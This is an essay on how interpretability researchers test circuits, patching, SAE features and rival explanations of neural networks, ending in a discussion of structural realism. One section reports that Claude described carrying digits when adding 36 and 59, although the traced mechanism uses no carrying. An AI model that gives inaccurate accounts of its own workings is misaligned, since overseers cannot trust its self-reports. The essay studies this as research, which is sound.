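*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still considers head ablation the strongest available method for establishing causes in networks. That is reasonable compared with only observing which heads are active, but ablating single heads is no longer the only kind of intervention. Some newer methods learn which parts to remove together, removing as much as possible while keeping the output close to the original. These methods can find small, faithful circuits, but their objective favors keeping only one of two redundant parts, which makes separate tests of completeness more important.

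### Does the method of removal matter?

The 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues calculated it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other reasonable procedures. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and scores were lower again when heads were ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit did not use them. Ablating connections between heads rather than whole heads gave higher scores. The version that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%.

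The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which gave their circuit the lower score. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many sentences.

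To see whether one of the two ablation methods was wrong, researchers examined tiny transformers whose weights came from a known program instead of from training. One of these programs reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". One connection in its network carries information about each character's position in the sequence. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems necessary. Resample ablation replaces it with position information from another input, which is identical, so the connection seems unnecessary.

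Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. Zero ablation shows that the network needs information about the positions, while resample ablation shows that the connection carries nothing that varies between inputs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits made no mistakes on this network when their results, which relied on resample ablation, were compared with an answer key for resample ablation. They had appeared to make mistakes only because researchers had used a key for zero ablation.

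In their study of the GPT-2 circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over sentences that also called for a name. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the names in a sentence, but not what makes it produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include that mechanism.

### The patching illusion

Patching a component replaces its whole activation. If a feature is a direction in that activation, researchers may want to patch only along that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can have exactly the predicted effect even when the network does not normally use the direction.

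Their simplest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. When the input is *x*, its three hidden units have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

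If the input is 3, the activations are (3, 0, 3). A researcher patches in activations from a run on the number 5, where the activations are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose she instead patches along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but patching adds 1 to both units. The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3, which is also 5. Her patch has created a new route through the second unit, which is normally inactive, but she might conclude that the network ordinarily passes the number along this direction.

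Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which automatically looks for a direction that changes the output in a desired way when patched. Patching in information from a sentence with Mary and John in the opposite order was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. One search covered a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer that processes each token on its own. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. Another search covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

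| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction has a large effect while patching the whole layer has none, which is suspicious. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. The direction in the residual stream does not have these problems, and further experiments supported its role, so patching along a direction can work.

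In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The objection is a good one for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that if we rotate the axes used to describe its activations, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the number. Nothing about this network makes the original axes the right ones. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

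The success of the patch is poor evidence that the model relies on that direction, because the GPT-2 layer as a whole does not push the model towards the other name when the order of the names changes. This is true even if the layer contains two real pathways that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find that implausible, because they reason that a similar direction should exist in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two parts exchanging a feature.

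### Formal tests and benchmarks

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They tested six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can therefore recognise a good circuit, so the mixed results may mean that trained networks don't divide into circuits as neatly as the ideal requires.

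The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The second part scores methods by whether changing the variable at that location changes the model's behaviour as expected. DAS did best on it, while SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

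This result is disappointing for anyone who expects SAEs to recover the variables a network uses. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since DAS is trained to find a variable that the researcher specifies and an SAE is not. DAS also found the misleading direction in GPT-2. A benchmark that scores directions by the effects of changing them could give such a direction a high score, so a high score does not rule out the illusion.

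*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Successful circuit-finding entries combined several methods or filtered out parts whose contributions were unstable. Entries that searched for variables did better with non-linear methods, but more flexible methods also make it easier to find a match that means little.

### Attribution graphs in Claude

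The experiments on GPT-2 tested one circuit for one kind of sentence. Anthropic's attribution graphs, such as the diagram of the Dallas example, trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how these graphs are built and tested.

A replacement model is the original network with a cross-layer transcoder in place of its MLP layers. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded the easiest cases and those the original got wrong. Adding the error terms for a prompt and holding the attention patterns fixed guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so this match is no evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original.

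With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the graph shows these contributions as arrows. The graph can therefore include two contributing features even if either would have been enough on its own. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a requirement, because several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel. They then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of its features and explaining about 20% less of the behaviour.

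The graph's predictions about which features influence which others agreed fairly well with the effects of ablating features (the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the team made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for influence between nearby layers than for influence that passes through many layers.

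Some of the checks are weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

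Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline to say which sport Michael Jordan plays, although the proposed mechanism suggests it would. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. These problems arose even among the roughly one quarter of prompts where the method gave useful insight.

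Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves further gaps in what the graph shows. When Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the letter came from the correct option but not how the model identified that option as correct.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

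Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, which disrupted the path for the last digit but had little effect on the estimate of the size. Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are separate, but the exact wrong answers are harder to explain.

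The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, which is the sum of 1959 and 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than another arithmetic problem would provide, because the label held in a very different context.

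When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before. Claude was right that 6 and 9 produce the final 5, but the paths they found involve no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

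The graph is incomplete, so the evidence that Claude uses these two paths is stronger than the evidence that it never carries a digit. But Claude's explanation is clearly not a reliable guide to how it works, and a researcher who had only asked Claude would have missed the estimate of the answer's size.

### When is a feature load-bearing?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to show what probes and interventions can establish. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that a researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work the same way on new prompts designed to get around it.

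Two accounts of a network can predict the same results for every intervention that researchers have tried, but different results for one they have not. Similarly, two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, can look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

A good test therefore needs several interventions and a control. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which studies whether models' written reasoning is faithful, tests whether the same set of features is both necessary and sufficient for a model's answer. Ablating these features made the answer less probable, and patching in only these features restored an average of 105% of its original probability. As a control, the paper repeatedly patches in the same number of randomly chosen features. Recovery above 100% means that the patched model was not in quite the same state as the original, perhaps because,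 as the paper suggests, patching removed features that interfered with the answer.

Researchers should specify the inputs and the method of removal before they claim that a network relies on a feature. Changing the feature should then alter the output as they predicted, and by much more than a similar change to random features or directions. The taxi experiment included such a control, using directions for random intersections. The change should also stay within the feature's normal range, because a network pushed into an unusual state may use pathways it otherwise never uses.

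Because parts of a network can be redundant, two further checks are needed. Holding the other parts at their usual activity prevents a backup from hiding the feature's contribution. Removing parts in groups reveals features that do the same job, such as A and B when both are always active. The network relies on having at least one feature of such a pair.

Finally, the explanation should predict what happens on a new kind of input. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit, so it supports their account of the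 strategy more than their choice of heads. The evidence for the name movers is their direct effect on the output, which is large on these sentences when the other heads are held fixed.

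## Is an explanation that predicts a network's activity the correct one?

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams studied how neural networks carry out the same algorithmic task. Their explanations each seemed valid for the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to show that interpretability researchers need criteria for choosing between rival explanations. Intervening on a network does not settle every such dispute, because incompatible explanations can predict the same results.

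### The double no-miracles argument

In the companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a strong case for trusting a successful explanation. They apply the no-miracles argument twice, first to the network and then to a researcher's explanation of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with the argument from task success, from which they conclude that a very successful network already contains an explanation of its own answers, in the form of computations over learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the "ur-explanation".

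Shortcuts are a problem for this step, but the second step can avoid most of that problem. A network that identifies fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them still has an internal mechanism, which a researcher can describe correctly or incorrectly.

The second step sets two conditions for a researcher's explanation:

- The explanation very successfully predicts the relevant information in the network's activations at every layer.
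- Interventions show that those activations meet Harding's three criteria for a representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if explanations that met both conditions routinely failed to match the ur-explanation.

The first condition requires explanatory as well as behavioural faithfulness. The difference can be seen in exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1, because different algorithms can compute it. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, then returns 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then returns 1 if either check succeeds.

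| A | B | First algorithm: at least one | First algorithm: not both | Second algorithm: only A | Second algorithm: only B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the same outputs as any network that computes XOR, but their intermediate values differ. When the inputs change from two 0s to two 1s, the intermediate values change in the first algorithm but not in the second. A researcher might therefore expect to learn from a network's activations which algorithm it uses.

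Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Nanda's explanation of modular addition meets the stricter standard. They admit that some other explanations predict individual layers less well, and that the model's performance changes noticeably when researchers replace part of its computation with these explanations. They also think that passing a statistical test like Shi's at a demanding enough level would be evidence of explanatory faithfulness, but that the levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

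The paper also concludes that a network has only one ur-explanation, which neither step establishes. A network has only one set of activations on a given input, but an explanation compresses them, and there may be several good ways to do that. If incompatible explanations all meet the conditions, they cannot all match the only correct one.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to choose between rivals by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its makers already had. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they did not have. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it would if it treated them separately:

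co-explanation = log (probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½. If it treats them as independent, it gives the pair a probability of ¼. If it attributes them to a single mechanism that produces both or neither, the pair's probability is ½, and the explanation's co-explanation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit.

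Another virtue, hard-to-varyness, comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose someone adds an exception to cover an awkward result. If the exception takes 8 bits to describe and improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls by 5 bits, so the exception is not worth adding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. These virtues can reveal a bad explanation, but they may not identify a single best one. Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, because the test compares each only with its close variants. If they also make the same predictions, they are equally accurate and fruitful, so the choice depends mostly on simplicity.

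### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network can pass the tests that interpretability researchers use. They used networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" divides interpretability methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that gives the same outputs as the full network, then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether the two outputs still agree.

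Méloux and colleagues first tried both strategies on a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for combinations of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with its neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 of these interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500, although a diagram in the paper gives only 25 distinct explanations. With the other strategy, they tested only the two XOR algorithms in the table above. When they matched an algorithm's variables to neurons, 159 of the mappings passed every intervention, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

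A network has so many interpretations partly because several labels can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1 and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron appears to compute OR if anything above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. Each choice of threshold also affects the possible labels for neurons in the next layer, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

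As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

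These results are a serious problem for the double no-miracles argument. If only one of the 159 matches is correct and nothing else distinguishes them, each has about a 0.6% chance of being the right one, even though it passed the test perfectly.

A defender of the argument can reply that some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections they do not need, since a circuit passes the first test as long as its outputs are right. The tests also demand less than the double argument, which requires an explanation to predict the activations at every layer. And XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers have little evidence for choosing between rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added task, up to four. A large language model performs far more tasks, but it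 also has far more neurons, so these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Rival circuits in language models

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many neurons such a change needs. Using smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as one whose answer is Simba. Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096.

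Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 cases, each one question in one model. In 17 of these cases, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could produce the change alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link is only suggestive.

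Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to predict D. They used an automatic method to find 75 circuits in five models, some with common tokens and some with rare ones. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, which suggested that the models had a special mechanism for them. But the connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

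Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers cannot assume that alternative circuits always are.

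### Do two dictionaries contain the same features?

A random seed sets a sparse autoencoder's starting weights. If the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary are the model's real features, training with another seed should produce the same directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both directions had a close match in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When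 they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains only one dictionary will therefore miss some features that seem meaningful.

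The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small. Some features from a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction when inserted into a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, as finer versions or combinations of its features.

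They then trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. All the parts it found, across every feature, accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so they are not a complete list of basic features either.

### Good scores from random features

A label that accurately predicts when a feature is active does not show that the network learned that feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They had another language model label the features and scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for fully trained models.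 This may be because even a random network preserves patterns in its input, so a feature can respond reliably to one word. The scores did not reflect a difference that Heap and colleagues found in later layers, where features were less tied to single words in trained models but stayed simple in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained models but made the SAE's features partly random by keeping each one within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also reproduced 79% of the variation in the model's activations (the explained variance), compared with 85%.

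In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This is direct evidence that an SAE can predict activations fairly well with mostly wrong features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their argument requires a higher level of success than 71%.

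### Making features more consistent

Later results on seeds are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares SAE designs that limit the number of active features in different ways, each with roughly 60 active at a time.

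| SAE design | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.0% | 0.3% | 16.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 71.6% | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 10.8% |

The most consistent design also leaves the most unexplained, so a researcher cannot choose a dictionary by consistency alone. These figures cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that write features into the reconstruction, not the ones that detect them.

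In the TopK dictionaries, removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, few features were stable, although many still had labels that scored well.

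The unstable features tended to lie in regions of activation space that the dictionaries shared, so they were not just noise. Two arrows at right angles can describe every point on a plane, and so can the same two arrows rotated by 30 degrees. Different seeds may lead to the same plane but different arrows. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 features and placed 20 of them on a single plane. Those 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

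Researchers can also aim for consistency directly. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should prioritize it, and report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries and built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often. These were more stable than ordinary dictionaries and explained nearly as much variance. However, features that point in similar directions may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends removing each of two matched features and checking whether the output changes in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

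### Would better criteria leave only one explanation?

One response to these rival explanations is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm match interventions on the network. Full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all the network's states, and researchers need a causal reason for leaving any part out.

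Stricter tests eliminate bad explanations. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed important for naming capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, so they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher if they kept all the outgoing connections of its parts instead of only those their method had selected.

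Only the network itself accounts for every activation exactly, and a copy of the network explains nothing. So any useful explanation leaves something out, and researchers can reasonably disagree about what to omit.

Another response is to accept several explanations as correct at different levels of detail. This works well for some of the SAE results. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters, digits and a few symbols), while a larger dictionary has separate features for its letters and its digits, and these can both be correct. Similarly, "OR" and "AND" are both partial summaries of the neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

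But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. If one explanation places a variable in one group of neurons and a rival places it in another, they cannot both identify the only place where the network stores it. The network could store the variable in both groups, but that would be a different explanation from either original.

The remaining option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but which explanation is simplest depends on what we count. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. Or it could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The six-feature dictionary is simpler if we count all the features, but the nine-feature dictionary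 is simpler if we count only the active ones. SAE training favours the nine-feature dictionary whenever the SAE is large enough to hold it, whether or not the network itself treats colour and shape separately.

Simplicity is still a good reason to remove parts that do nothing, but it is a weaker reason to prefer one mechanism over another that needs an extra neuron. In Méloux's experiments, simplicity could not single out one explanation.

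### What the acceptable explanations agree on

A realist can believe some mechanism claims without knowing which explanation is correct. If every explanation that passes the tests implies the same claim, that claim is true as long as one of the explanations is true. For instance, the clock and the pizza are rival explanations of how a network adds, but both imply that the network represents numbers as points on circles.

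For the copying task, the connections shared by all 75 circuits are much better candidates for belief than those that appear in only some. Similarly, Yavuz checked four different groups of four neurons that each made one model answer "Simba", and all four groups contained the same two neurons. The claim that these two matter is safer than any claim about the full set of 12. When two groups have no neuron in common, we can conclude only that either group is enough to change the answer.

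Every pair of explanations can agree on something without all of them having anything in common. In 9 of Yavuz's cases, every two working groups shared at least one neuron, but any given neuron may not have belonged to all of them. For example, every two of the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} overlap, but no neuron is in all three.

About half of the features in a TopK SAE dictionary for GPT-2 are stable, so claims about them still hold when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. For many of the other features, the model's activity still varies within the same region, but the retrained SAE uses different directions to describe it.

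Explanations can also agree because researchers produced them in the same way. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so an earlier study that matched features between those SAEs may have overestimated how consistent the features are. Korznikov's dictionaries would also agree closely if they all started from the same random directions. Nineteenth-century models of light agreed on the ether, which does not exist. Agreement is better evidence when the methods could easily have given different results, for example because they use different seeds, dictionary sizes or ways of removing a part of the network.

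How much a realist can believe also depends on how many explanations the tests rule out. Weak tests leave many explanations, which have little in common. If a new intervention ruled out every explanation in which the neuron in the XOR example computes AND, and the neuron computed OR in all the remaining ones, then a realist could also believe that it computes OR.

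## Is it safer to believe in structure than in features?

Explanations of a network can differ on what its parts represent and still describe the same relations between them. Structural realists would recommend believing in those relations while leaving open what the parts represent. Their main example comes from nineteenth-century optics, where scientists kept an equation after abandoning its author's account of what light is.

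### Fresnel's equation

When a ray of light hits glass, the surface reflects part of it and lets the rest through. Fresnel worked out how much it reflects. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line at right angles to the surface, and let *r* be the same angle for the ray inside the glass. If the light vibrates at right angles to the plane that contains the rays (perpendicular polarisation), the reflected share of its intensity is

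*R* = (sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*))²

Suppose the light arrives at 30° and the glass has a refractive index of 1.5. Then sin *r* is 0.5/1.5, which makes *r* about 19.5°. The formula gives (sin 10.5° / sin 49.5°)², or about 0.058, so the glass reflects about 5.8% of the light.

Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an elastic solid ether, and he compared the ether's movements in the incoming and reflected light. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism yields the same equation and the same 5.8%, but the quantities compared are the strengths of electric fields.

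Worrall concluded in 1989 that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). He thought this answered both main arguments in the realism debate. In his view, Fresnel's success was no miracle, because light has the structure his equations describe, and abandoning the ether gives no reason to doubt that structure, since later theory kept it.

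The encyclopedia describes a similar continuity in chemistry. Phlogiston theorists and Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when something burns, but both treated burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (turning them to powder by heating) as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

Scientists may keep an equation just because it is useful, so its survival alone does not show that it describes the structure of the world. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos on the possibility that keeping structure is "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

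In 1998, James Ladyman distinguished two forms of structural realism. Worrall holds the epistemic form, that we can know only the structure of the unobservable world, even if there is more to it. Ladyman defends the ontic form, which is roughly that structure is all there is. The epistemic form needs adjusting for a network, because researchers can read every activation exactly but don't know what the activations stand for. The counterpart of the ontic form would be that standing for Texas is nothing more than having a certain place among the network's other states.

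### Newman's objection

Both forms assume that a description of relations alone tells us something substantial. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that it tells us almost nothing.

Suppose someone claims that there are three things and a relation that puts them in order, without saying what the things are or what the relation is. Take a spoon, a coin and a key. In mathematics, a relation between things is just a set of pairs, so we can write one down:

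(spoon, coin), (coin, key), (spoon, key)

This relation puts the spoon first, the coin second and the key third, so the claim is true. If we replace the last pair with (key, spoon), the same objects form a circle. Three things can form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of a thing with itself. A relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. Every structure that three things can have is among them. The original claim is therefore true of any three things, and implies only that there are at least three.

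Fresnel's equation has more content than this, because people can measure angles and brightness. Structural realists often keep such observable terms and replace only the theoretical ones, so that "the ether vibrates" becomes "something has a property that varies in this way". Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. Newman's objection then applies to the part of the theory about unobservable things, which reduces to the claim that there are enough of them. The rest of the theory's content is its observable predictions, which antirealists already accept. Saatsi, who defends an alternative to structural realism, calls this a problem of unintended models, meaning arrangements that make the claim true although nobody had them in mind.

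One reply is that only some relations count. If the relation has to be "is lighter than", we could weigh the spoon, the coin and the key and find that they are not in the claimed order. The claim now has content, but only because it names a particular relation, so it is no longer purely structural.

### Structural claims about networks

A structural world claim is that relations among a network's states match relations in the world. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in language models along which activity follows the order of historical events. The activity for one event falls between the activity for an earlier event and the activity for a later one. (Whether different networks share the same structure is a separate question.)

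A structural mechanism claim is that a network's causal organisation matches an algorithm's. Causal abstraction makes this precise. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of pictures, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree.

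They also describe a small network that does this task when each picture is coded as 0 or 1. Call the inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄. The first layer has four units, which compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃ and turn negative results into zero. The first two units are both zero when the first pair matches, and the last two are both zero when the second pair matches. If *d*₁ is the sum of the first two units and *d*₂ is the sum of the last two, the later layers compute

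*y* = |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and again turn negative results into zero. An output of zero means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

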